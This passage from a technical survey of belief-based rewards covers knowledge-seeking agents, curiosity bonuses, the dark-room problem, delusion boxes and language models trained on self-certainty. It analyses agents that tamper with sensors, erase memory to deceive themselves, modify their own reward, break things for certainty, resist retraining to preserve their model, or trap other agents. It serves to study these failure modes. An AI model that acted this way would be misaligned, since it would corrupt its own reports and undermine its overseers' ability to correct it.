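The entropy-seeking agent maximizes V_Ent, the surprise it expects from the whole sequence of observations. The information-seeking agent maximizes V_IG, the expected fall in the entropy of w by step m. By the identity above, V_Ent equals V_IG plus the noise the agent expects. The two agents behave alike if every hypothesis is deterministic, because then there is no noise. If some hypotheses involve randomness, the entropy-seeking agent can do best by finding the noisiest thing in its environment and staying with it.

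Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed the information-seeking agent for environments of this kind. They proved that it doesn't count noise as information and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes. AIXI generally does not, as Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, point out: it learns how much reward its own policy earns, and it can stop exploring too early to learn about the alternatives. (In the "delusion box" of Ring and Orseau, knowledge-seeking and other agents can alter their own inputs.)

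Even the information-seeking agent may never become certain. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday counts against it, and there is always another version with a later date.

Leike and Hutter also found a case in which the entropy-seeking agent chooses an uninformative action even though the environment has no noise. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that may stop producing observations, so the probabilities they assign add up to less than one. Suppose two such hypotheses are equally likely. Action α has a 10% chance of producing an observation, which is a 0 under one hypothesis and a 1 under the other. Action β has a 50% chance of producing an observation, which is a 0 under both, so only α can distinguish the hypotheses. Yet the entropy formula gives 0.432 for α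 and 0.5 for β, because it treats β's missing probability as surprise. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one corrects this, giving 1 bit for α and 0 for β.

The missing probability matters for other goals too. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wide class of utility functions over histories, with Orseau's agents as special cases. It shows that the designer must decide whether to treat the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what comes next. If it is treated as a chance of death, the designer must assign a utility to histories that end early.

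An agent can also seek information for the sake of reward. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, calculates how much information it could gain over a long stretch of steps. If that amount is above a threshold, it behaves exactly like the information-seeking agent for that stretch. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward. The threshold falls toward zero over time, so the agent never permanently stops exploring, and in the long run it does as well on average as an agent that knew the environment from the start. An analyst who saw only one of its exploration phases could not distinguish it from an agent whose only goal is knowledge.

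### Knowledge-seeking agents in simulation

Because AIXI is incomputable, Aslanides tested scaled-down versions of these agents in AIXIjs, a program that runs in a web browser. The agents move through a maze on a 10-by-10 grid and can sense only whether the four neighboring tiles are walls. One tile is a dispenser that gives 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step. The agents plan six steps ahead.

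The two entropy-seeking agents were the Shannon agent, whose reward is the surprise −log₂ ξ(e), and the Square agent, whose reward is −ξ(e). The Square agent's reward also favors improbable observations but cannot go above zero. In one experiment, Aslanides put a tile that produces random observations next to the starting position. Both entropy-seeking agents stayed to watch it and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored the maze.

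A second experiment had no noise tile. Aslanides gave the agents one of two sets of hypotheses. In the first, the agent knows the maze but not where the dispenser is. In the second, it has a separate belief about every tile, so it learns nothing about the rest of the maze when it finds the dispenser. The table shows how much of the maze each agent had explored after 200 steps, as the mean and standard deviation over 50 runs.

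| Agent | Uncertain only about the dispenser's location | Uncertain about every tile |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Entropy-seeking (Square) | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking (Shannon) | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

The information-seeking agent explored more in both conditions, but its lead in the first is small compared with the variation between runs. In that condition, an agent has nothing left to learn once it has found the dispenser. The information-seeking agent then has no reason to prefer any action and wanders at random, which accounts for at least part of its lead. The gap between the two entropy-seeking agents in the second condition may come from the planner. The planner's calculations use the highest reward an agent could receive, but the Shannon agent's reward has no upper limit.

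The entropy-seeking agents' behavior after finding the dispenser matters more to an analyst. They stayed on it, as an agent that wanted points would, although earning points was not their goal. They stayed because the dispenser's irregular payouts were the only thing left that they could not predict, at about 0.81 bits of surprise per step. In the condition with one uncertain location, both entropy-seeking agents earned more points on average than a version of AIXI whose goal was to earn points, and Aslanides had no good explanation for this result. If the dispenser paid out every time, its payouts would be predictable, and the entropy-seeking agents would have no reason to stay.

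The experiments also show how much an agent's curiosity depends on its hypotheses, since the same reward for information gain led to nearly complete exploration with one set and aimless wandering with the other. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe a run in which the information-seeking agent found the dispenser early and walked on. By step 440 it had explored more than 90% of the maze, and it was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because each visit refined its estimate of how likely the tile was to dispense reward. An analyst who assumed that the agent was uncertain only about the dispenser's location would be unable to explain these return visits.

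### Curiosity bonuses in deep learning

Calculating information gain takes a lot of computation. For every step the planner simulates, it has to update the probability of each hypothesis and then compute the entropy of the resulting distribution. Aslanides found that the worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. A neural network that predicts video frames has no short list of hypotheses, so its belief about the environment would have to be a distribution over its weights, of which there may be millions.

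VIME, which Houthooft and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates that distribution. Each weight of its prediction network has a mean and a variance instead of a single value. After an observation, VIME updates these and rewards the agent with the divergence of the new distribution from the old one. This is a belief reward, although the belief is approximate. On the fair-coin screen, the distribution should settle and the bonus should fade.

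In 2017, Pathak and colleagues rewarded prediction error instead, which requires only an ordinary network. To limit the effect of noise, they had the agent predict a compressed description of the next image. They trained the network that produces this description to identify which action the agent had just taken, so the description should mostly leave out things the agent cannot influence, such as leaves moving in the wind or a screen that flips a coin by itself. It still includes noise that the agent can trigger. If the agent has a remote control that switches to a random channel, the picture helps reveal whether the agent pressed the button, but the agent cannot predict which channel will come up.

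Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues published in 2018, computes a bonus from the current image instead of predicting the next observation. One network has fixed random weights and turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the bonus. The error is small for images like those it has trained on, so the bonus measures how unfamiliar an image is. The coin screen has only two images, so the bonus disappears once the second network has learned both, even if the agent still has no idea whether the coin is fair. A screen of static never shows the same picture twice, so the bonus lasts until the second network has learned to reproduce the first network's numbers for static in general.

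All of these bonuses can produce an agent that seeks out whatever is new, but they reward different things, and only VIME's is a function of a belief about how the environment works. When developers say they trained an agent to be curious, an analyst therefore needs to know which formula they used. The formula alone doesn't establish what the agent wants after training.

The planners in Cooper and Velasquez (2026) don't need a bonus on the weights of a prediction network, because they already have the rules of their environment.

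### Variety instead of knowledge

The maximum occupancy principle also uses no external rewards, but it favors variety. An agent that follows it tries to make its future path through actions and states as unpredictable as possible. In the simulations in *Seeking entropy* (2022), this objective alone produced hide-and-seek, a kind of dancing and a basic form of altruism.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extend the principle to agents that cannot see everything. At each step, the agent earns

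H(a | s, b) + β H(s′, b′ | s, b, a)

where s is the part of the state that it can see and b is its belief about the rest. The first term measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is. The second measures how unpredictable its next visible state and next belief are, and β sets the weight on this.

With a positive β, the second term rewards unpredictable outcomes, not certainty or information gain. If the agent is at fifty-fifty about the machine, a test has two equally likely results, so the term contributes 1 bit. If the agent is almost sure that the machine is sound, a test hardly changes its belief. But the two readings lead to slightly different beliefs, so the term still contributes about 0.72 bits. The agent would therefore have a reason to go on testing long after it had almost stopped learning from the tests. It would also have a reason to watch the coin screen, because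 the picture is part of the visible state, and this would bring back the noisy-television problem.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set β to zero in their simulations, so the agent is rewarded only for the variety of its actions. This is not a belief reward of the form ρ(b), because it depends on how the agent spreads its choices, not on what it believes. The agent uses its belief only to plan, as it would in an ordinary POMDP.

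Their agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source is sometimes empty, and the agent can tell only by going there. Every step uses one unit of energy, a meal restores 15, and the agent can store 30. An agent with no energy left can only stay where it is. The reward for varying its actions is at most ln 5, or about 1.61 nats per step, when five actions are available, and zero when only one is. The agent therefore avoids starving without any reward for food or survival.

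The agent roamed the grid and often switched between the two sources when its energy was above about 15. Below that, it went more directly to food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared it with an active inference agent, which minimizes expected free energy and so prefers places where its observations are reliable. The active inference agent mostly stayed near one source. It traveled between the sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the maximum occupancy agent, even when its randomness was set so that the two agents varied their actions about equally and lived about equally long.

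The maximum occupancy agent gets no reward for resolving uncertainty, though it could easily be mistaken for the more curious of the two agents. In the version of the grid where eating does not affect the supply, its belief that a source is full drops from 1 to 0.8 one step after it leaves, then to 0.68, and continues toward 0.5. Each trip back resolves that uncertainty, but the agent makes the trips because they are among the many things it can do without starving.

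## Three ways an agent can satisfy a goal about its own beliefs

An agent with a goal about its own beliefs can pursue it by observing the world, by changing the world so that there is less to be uncertain about, or by altering the beliefs themselves. Its choice depends on the exact reward and the resources each option requires.

### Repairing, breaking and covering the machine

The agent that earns 1 − H(b) had to test the machine with the glass in place, because testing was the only way to become certain. When every action is available, it has no reason to test. One test carries a penalty of 0.05, after which the agent earns 0.278 per step. A repair carries no penalty and makes the agent certain at once that the machine is sound, so it earns 1 at every step from then on. Breaking the machine works equally well, so the agent has no preference between the two.

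Small differences would decide whether the agent repairs or breaks the machine. It would break the machine if that took less effort. It would also favor whichever condition lasts longer. Suppose a sound machine has a 10% chance of failing at each step, while a faulty one stays faulty. If the agent repairs the machine and then leaves it alone, its reward drops from 1 to 0.531 after one step and to 0.299 after two. If it breaks the machine, its reward stays at 1. Things break by themselves more often than they repair themselves, so a certainty reward can easily favor breaking them.

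An agent whose reward is b(sound), the probability it assigns to the machine being sound, plans exactly as the world-state agent does, because this reward is linear in the belief. It repairs the machine and never breaks it. Covering the sensor doesn't help, because it leaves the agent's belief at 0.5.

That changes if the agent can make its belief inaccurate. Suppose it covers the sensor, erases its memory of having done so, and tests five times. It now has five "sound" readings and no reason to distrust them, so its belief in "sound" rises to 0.999 even if the machine is faulty. The table gives the average reward per step that each agent then earns, when the machine is initially equally likely to be sound or faulty. The observation agent's figures assume that it tests at every step unless it has covered the sensor.

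| Strategy | Observation agent | World-state agent | Agent rewarded for believing "sound" | Certainty agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the machine | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Break the machine | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cover the sensor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cover the sensor, forget, then test five times | 1 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.989 |

### Watching and controlling

In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained agents in small simulated worlds using only rewards of this kind. Each agent saw only part of its surroundings, and a neural network learned to maintain a belief about the rest. One world had an empty room and a room with five moving particles, which the agent could freeze by tagging. In another, the agent stood in the middle of an arena and could turn and shoot approaching monsters. A third contained a bouncing box that the agent could freeze or trap against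 a wall.

The agents rewarded for information gain found the moving objects and watched them, but generally did not interfere. In the arena, such an agent turned until a monster was close and then kept it in view. An agent rewarded for holding beliefs similar to those it had held earlier in the episode shot the monsters it could see, then looked back and forth across the area it had cleared. The agent rewarded for certainty behaved in much the same way, but killed fewer monsters and left more in view.

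The difference comes from how Rhinehart and colleagues measured information gain. Like Lauri and colleagues, they measured it from the belief the agent predicts just before each observation, so the information-gain agent loses nothing when a monster's random movements make it less certain. It earns a reward each time it looks and removes that uncertainty, so it gains more from a live monster than a dead one. The certainty agent loses reward whenever its uncertainty rises, so it has a reason to stop the monster from moving.

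An agent rewarded for this kind of gain would keep testing until another test would gain it less than the 0.05 penalty for testing. It would neither repair nor break the machine, since that would leave it nothing to find out. It might also create uncertainty in order to resolve it. If the machine had a switch that reset its condition at random, the agent could switch and test indefinitely, gaining 0.278 each round minus the 0.05 penalty. If its reward were instead the total drop in entropy, each reset would erase whatever certainty it had gained, so the switch would be useless. Rhinehart and colleagues also note that an agent seeking information may set off chaotic events that it only partly understands.

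The paper's preferred reward is higher when the agent's current belief is close to the average of its beliefs so far. This gives the agent a motive to stop even predictable change. Suppose the machine alternated between sound and faulty on a known schedule. An agent rewarded for certainty would always know the machine's condition and would leave it alone. But the average belief would be fifty-fifty, so an agent with the preferred reward would want to stop the machine from alternating. In the experiments, the agent with this reward sought out the particles and stopped them, froze the box, and shot monsters reliably.

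These results come from three training runs for each reward, and the explanations of the agents' behavior are partly the researchers' interpretation. The results do show that an agent can learn to control its surroundings from a reward computed only from its beliefs. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots rewarded for stable beliefs would probably learn to trap or disable one another. Such a robot might also trap or destroy nearby living things, unless it estimated that cooperating would better reduce its future uncertainty.

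### The dark room

For comparison, Rhinehart and colleagues trained an agent to minimize the surprise of its observations. It often stayed in the empty room, where nothing moved, and left the particles alone.

The free-energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is the basis of active inference. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents it as a theory of brain function built on minimizing surprise. Critics have long argued that an animal with only this aim should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (Lundh, 2026) quotes a recent version of this objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and argues that it fails.

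Defenders of the principle reply that surprise depends on what the agent expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how surprising an agent's states are in themselves over the long run from how surprising they are given the agent's own model. An animal whose model includes being fed and hydrated would be very surprised to be starving in the dark. As Lundh notes, some animals do live in caves, and their models make darkness unsurprising.

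But hunger alone doesn't get the agent out of the room, because an agent lying in the dark can predict that it will get hungrier. To leave, it has to expect a full stomach and keep expecting one while it is hungry. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark describe goals as predictions held with high precision, meaning the agent gives them a lot of weight. Sun and Firestone summarize the idea in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, saying that an agent predicts favorable outcomes and then acts to make the predictions come true.

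If an agent predicts that it will be fed and eats to make the prediction true, an analyst will find it hard to distinguish that prediction from an ordinary reward for being fed. The prediction explains why the agent leaves the dark room, but not by giving it a desire to know anything. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent whose model favored dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" in seeking them out. The claim that an agent minimizes surprise therefore predicts little until someone specifies what the agent expects.

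Another reply is that an agent that minimizes expected free energy also values information, so it would turn on the light when it entered a dark room. Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* that the value placed on information follows from the mathematics when an agent plans over a sequence of steps, so nobody has to add it by hand. On this account the agent does have a belief reward, but only while there is something to learn.

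Even with such a reward, an agent may settle in one place. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's active inference agent, for example, mostly stayed near one food source. When they made its choices less random, it survived longer and the entropy of its location fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats. That is like dividing its time evenly between two of the 25 squares instead of about 15. They expect such an agent to explore more widely in a world with more hidden variables to learn about.

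A goal of being certain about the hidden state differs from a goal of avoiding surprise. An agent that sits beside the untested machine and does nothing is never surprised, but it still has a full bit of uncertainty and earns nothing. The dark room can satisfy a certainty agent only if the agent's beliefs leave out what is happening elsewhere. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that an agent whose network had never learned that moving objects exist could choose not to move. To prevent this, they trained a separate policy to explore wherever the network predicted poorly, and used the resulting data to improve the network. A certainty agent that controlled its own learning would have a reason to avoid such data, since discovering a new object would give it something new to be uncertain about.

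### The delusion box

The picture over the machine's sensor is a simple example of a delusion box, which Ring and Orseau describe in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* as any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box, and the box applies the program to the observation that comes back. Ring and Orseau considered four idealized agents based on AIXI and gave arguments, though not full proofs, about which of them would use the box.

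- **The reinforcement-learning agent** receives its reward as part of each observation, so it has the box show the maximum reward of 1. If it would earn an average of r̄ without the box, it starts using the box by the time it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r̄) to the box's existence. With an average of 0.5, that is two-thirds.
- **The goal-seeking agent** has a goal defined by its observations. It has the box show the shortest sequence that counts as reaching the goal.
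- **The prediction-seeking agent** earns 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, so it has the box show something predictable.
- **The knowledge-seeking agent** wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. The output of a program it wrote itself cannot tell it about the world beyond the box, so it doesn't use the box consistently.

The reinforcement-learning agent can replace just the reward and still see everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them and could put them in danger. If the environment can rewrite an agent's code, the prediction-seeking agent needs information to protect itself, but gathering information leads to wrong predictions.

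Aslanides simulated a related case, in which a reward-seeking agent could modify itself. The agent searched a maze for a reward dispenser until a self-modification tile came within its planning horizon, then went straight to the tile. After that, every observation carried the maximum reward, and the agent stopped doing anything useful.

None of the four agents is rewarded for certainty about a hidden state, but the argument about the knowledge-seeking agent also applies to an agent that is. Such an agent learns nothing about the machine from a picture it put up itself. The same picture would satisfy the prediction-seeking agent, because it makes every reading predictable. "Wants to predict its observations" and "wants to know the state" are therefore different hypotheses.

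Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as designed. But resisting the delusion box doesn't make an agent safe. For example, the certainty agent breaks the machine without tampering with its sensor or believing anything false.

### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard wanted to keep agents out of the delusion box without limiting them to seeking knowledge, so he proposed computing their utility from a learned model of the world. In his second example, a variable the agent can observe directly keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new value at random. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its own observations,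 it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves them alone.

This agent has a world-state reward, and it needs accurate beliefs to act well. Hibbard acknowledges that this need can disappear, since in a deterministic world an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. Similarly, the world-state agent knows that the repaired machine is sound and will stay sound, so covering the sensor would neither help nor harm the agent. The proposal removes the reward for faking observations, but the agent has a reason to protect its sensors only while it needs them.

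The designer must also describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and the description has to match something in that model. In Hibbard's example, an agent rewarded for John Smith's health must be able to recognize both John Smith and health. If the model is wrong, the agent may pursue the wrong thing without any tampering. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an inaccurate model would cause simpler disasters first, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

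*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that some utility functions directly reward self-delusion, so basing utility on the state of the world doesn't guarantee protection against it. For example, the picture over the sensor is itself part of the world, and a careless designer could write a world-state reward that favors having it there.

### When the agent's model can change

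Everitt and colleagues analyzed a more general version of the proposal, in which the reward function takes the agent's belief state as input. The belief state is whatever summary of the past the agent uses to make predictions, such as a probability distribution or the internal state of a neural network. The agent's predictive model produces this summary, so changing the model can change what the agent is rewarded for.

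They give the example of two models that encode the same belief differently. One represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and the other as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the machine agent's reward is the first number, its probability that the machine is sound, and retraining then swaps the order. The reward is now the agent's probability that the machine is faulty, so the agent has a reason to break the machine. A certainty reward would stay the same after the swap, because both versions have the same entropy.

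Everitt and colleagues have the agent judge future outcomes with its current predictive model, and distinguish two ways it might plan. An agent that takes future changes into account expects its later actions to follow from whatever model it has by then. If it foresees the swap, it also foresees that it will break the machine, which is a loss by its current standards. Everitt and colleagues claim (Claim 8) that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. It could also protect its objective by making the reward function change to match the new model. The agent could therefore resist further training.

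An agent that ignores future changes to its model plans as if its current model will choose all its later actions. Claim 9 is that such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future models, so it neither protects nor corrupts them. It would let the engineers retrain it, but if they forgot to update the reward function after the swap, it would then break the machine.

Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the agent's beliefs and treated the agent better for holding some of them, the agent could have a reason to change its model.

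The claims also depend on the agent judging the future by its current model. Judged this way, the earlier plan to cover the sensor and forget would leave the agent confident for no good reason. The plan is then worth 0.5 per step if the agent is rewarded for believing "sound", and nothing if it is rewarded for certainty. An agent that instead maximizes whatever its reward function will later output expects 0.999 or 0.989, so it has a motive to deceive itself.

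In their experiments, Rhinehart and colleagues used the belief rewards to train the policy that chose actions, but not the network that formed the beliefs. This prevented one form of self-deception, because the rewards could not directly train the network to be overconfident. The agents could still influence it through the data they collected. The researchers trained the two separately for simplicity, and they note that earlier work had trained them together.

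### Reading the belief correctly

According to Everitt and colleagues, belief rewards solve sensor tampering only if the reward function correctly determines from the agent's belief state whether the task is complete. If the function misclassifies some belief states, the agent may seek those out. If the agent does not tamper with its model, the relationship between the world and its beliefs at least stays stable, so it is possible in principle to learn to interpret them.

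The belief state must also contain the relevant facts. Training a network to predict observations pushes it to track only what future observations might reveal. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its view, so the positions of the real ones still matter for predicting what it will see. If the picture over the machine's sensor could never come off, the network could predict every later reading without keeping any belief about the machine.

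They add that the reward function can encourage the agent to reveal how the task is going by rewarding it only when it is clear that the task is complete. This would discourage faking, but it also makes the reward nonlinear in the belief. Suppose the machine is behind glass again, and the agent earns 1 at each step when its belief in "sound" is above 0.95. A world-state agent would do nothing. This agent tests until "sound" readings outnumber "faulty" ones by three, which takes its belief to 0.985, or until success looks too unlikely to justify another test. Once its belief reaches 0.985, it would, like the museum guard, refuse another test even if testing carried no penalty, because a "faulty" reading would lower its belief to 0.941 and end the reward.

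## Training that pays a model for its own confidence or information gain

Rhinehart and colleagues did not use their belief rewards to train the network that formed the beliefs. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models without this separation. They calculate a reward from the model's probabilities and use it to change those probabilities. Anyone who suspects that a model has a goal about its own certainty should first check whether its training included such a reward.

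### Confidence as the only reward

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step t it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and it draws the next token from this distribution, pₜ. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a response of T tokens for its self-certainty:

(1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, so the reward is zero if the model assigns every token the same probability and rises as pₜ concentrates on a few tokens. Their method, Intuitor, has the model write seven responses to each problem, then raises the probability of those with above-average self-certainty, without ever using the correct answer. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also works with a reward for correct answers, so Zhao and colleagues could compare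 the two rewards directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The first two benchmarks in the table test mathematics and the other two test code.

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
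| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Other groups reward low entropy in pₜ instead. Apart from a constant, negative entropy is the same divergence with the distributions swapped, KL(pₜ ‖ U). The two rewards behave differently when the model is nearly certain. Suppose there are only four tokens, and the probability of the most likely one rises from 0.97 to 0.9997, with the rest split equally among the other three. KL(pₜ ‖ U) rises from 1.22 to 1.38 nats, just below its limit of 1.39, while self-certainty rises from 2.08 to 5.52 nats and has no upper limit.

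Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on math and coding prompts with negative entropy as the only reward. The models did about as well as models trained on 60,000 labeled examples, and better on some benchmarks. The researchers used performance on a validation set to decide when to stop each run, which matters because longer runs often go wrong.

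Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, tested whether the confidence signal itself caused such gains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on benchmark questions without the answers, and in most cases tested it on the same questions. The entropy reward raised its average accuracy over five benchmarks from 50.2% to 57.7%. Rewarding the model for putting its answer in the right format raised accuracy to 52.8%, as did assigning rewards at random, so about a third of the gain did not require the confidence signal.

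*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists contamination as another possible source of gains, since a model may have seen the benchmark during its original training. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* addresses this with a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on data cleaned of benchmark material. Minimizing entropy on a single unlabeled example for about ten training steps still produced substantial gains.

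Rewarding a model's confidence can help only when its more confident answers are more likely to be correct. Agarwal and colleagues found no improvement when Qwen2.5 had to reason about individual people's values. They also found smaller gains in mathematics for Llama-3.1-8B, which may have been less capable before the training.

### When confidence rises and accuracy falls

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained three Qwen models with self-certainty and two entropy rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. The early gains came mainly from the models following instructions better. As training continued, the models less often used words such as "but" and "wait", which often signal a change of direction in the reasoning. Models that were already instruction-tuned gained little. Prabhudesai and colleagues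 did see gains in such models, but they mostly trained on the same questions they used for testing, which may explain the difference.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One was majority voting, which rewards a response if its final answer is the most common among the model's samples. They tuned each method separately, but nearly all settings eventually degraded, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

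| Reward | How it is calculated | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Average of KL(U ‖ pₜ) | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |
| Token entropy | Minus the average of H(pₜ) | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory entropy | Average log probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of the tokens written | Very short responses |

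GRPO-style training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. With a majority-vote reward, if the majority answer stays the same, the best policy for one round multiplies the odds on that answer by e^(1/β). A real update goes only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that repeated updates drive the answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is correct. They also trained the model on 25 math problems, one at a time, with a reward based on trajectory entropy. The model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred on 22 of the problems, and its top answer changed between right and wrong on the other three.

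Accuracy can also rise and then fall while the reward function stays the same. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, prove this with a two-token model. Its first token is B, C or W, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and only C is correct. The second token is least predictable after B and most predictable after W. Training for self-certainty first shifts probability from B to C, which raises the chance of a correct response to about 52%. It then shifts probability to W, and the chance of a correct response falls to zero while self-certainty keeps growing. Lu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Intuitor's reward, and self-certainty rose while accuracy on MATH fell to zero for both models.

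In the most extreme collapse, a model gives the same answer to every problem. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this by the parameters that problems share. With N training problems, a parameter that affects one problem gets 1/N of the training signal, while a parameter that pushes every answer in the same direction gets a signal from all of them. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, so the shared push has longer to grow. Ding estimates the number of problems above which the model collapses as

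N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where λ is the strength of the shared effect, δ is the size of the random disturbance that starts it, and G is larger when the model begins less sure of its answers. Doubling λ cuts the safe number of problems to roughly a quarter. This fits an earlier result that Ding cites from He and colleagues, whose runs were stable with up to 128 problems and went wrong with 512 or more. When Ding removed the shared direction from a small network, the collapse disappeared, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

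*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) supports a simpler part of the explanation. Majority-vote training became stable when the researchers left out the cases where the majority was wrong. But finding those cases requires the correct answers, which majority-vote training was supposed to do without.

### Rewards that depend on the true answer

Two other kinds of reward use similar vocabulary but pay for something else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state a confidence q along with its answer. The reward is

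c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a scoring rule that gives the best expected result when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

Information-gain rewards for search agents also use the true answer. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes a reward for each search equal to the change in the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. In the previous sections, information gain instead meant a fall in entropy, which is positive whenever the agent becomes more certain, even of a wrong answer.

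To see how these rewards differ, suppose a model is asked a question with four possible answers, each a single token, and starts with a probability of 0.25 on each. After a search it is either confident, with 0.97 on one answer and 0.01 on each of the others, or hesitant, with 0.40 on one and 0.20 on each of the rest. It then gives its most probable answer and states that answer's probability as its confidence.

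| Reward | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Hesitant and right | Hesitant and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty of the answer token (nats) | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fall in entropy (nats) | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0.999 | −0.941 | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Change in probability of the true answer | 0.72 | −0.24 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

Self-certainty rewards the confident wrong answer about 40 times as much as the hesitant right one, while the Brier reward gives the confident wrong answer the lowest score of the four. An analyst can test any training formula the same way by holding the model's probabilities fixed and changing which answer is true. The training rewarded certainty if the reward stays the same, and at least partly rewarded being right if the reward changes.

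By this standard, Damani and colleagues' reward is ordinary. The true answer is part of the world's state, and stating an answer and a confidence is an action, so the reward has the form R(s, a). If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model maximizes this by choosing the answer with the highest p and stating q = p.

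Not every scoring rule has this property. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, a model that is right half the time and states 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. It could instead give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state zero confidence and get 0. When its chance of being right is below about 65%, the deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward. Such a rule would reduce accuracy mainly on hard questions, which is where *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) finds the losses from badly designed confidence rewards. Even with the Brier score, right and wrong answers both get a reward of 0 when the stated confidence is zero. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) argues that this overlap can destabilize training, and proposes a reward that is always higher for right answers than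 for wrong ones.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. With a reward for correctness alone, the model was right 63.0% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by 0.37 on average. When the reward also included the Brier term, the model was right 62.1% of the time, and its confidence was off by 0.03.

A scoring rule can also apply directly to a model's probabilities. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which the model samples an option a with probability pₐ and earns cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. On average this changes the model in the direction that improves its Brier score:

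Σₐ pₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇log pₐ = −½ ∇ Σₐ (cₐ − pₐ)²

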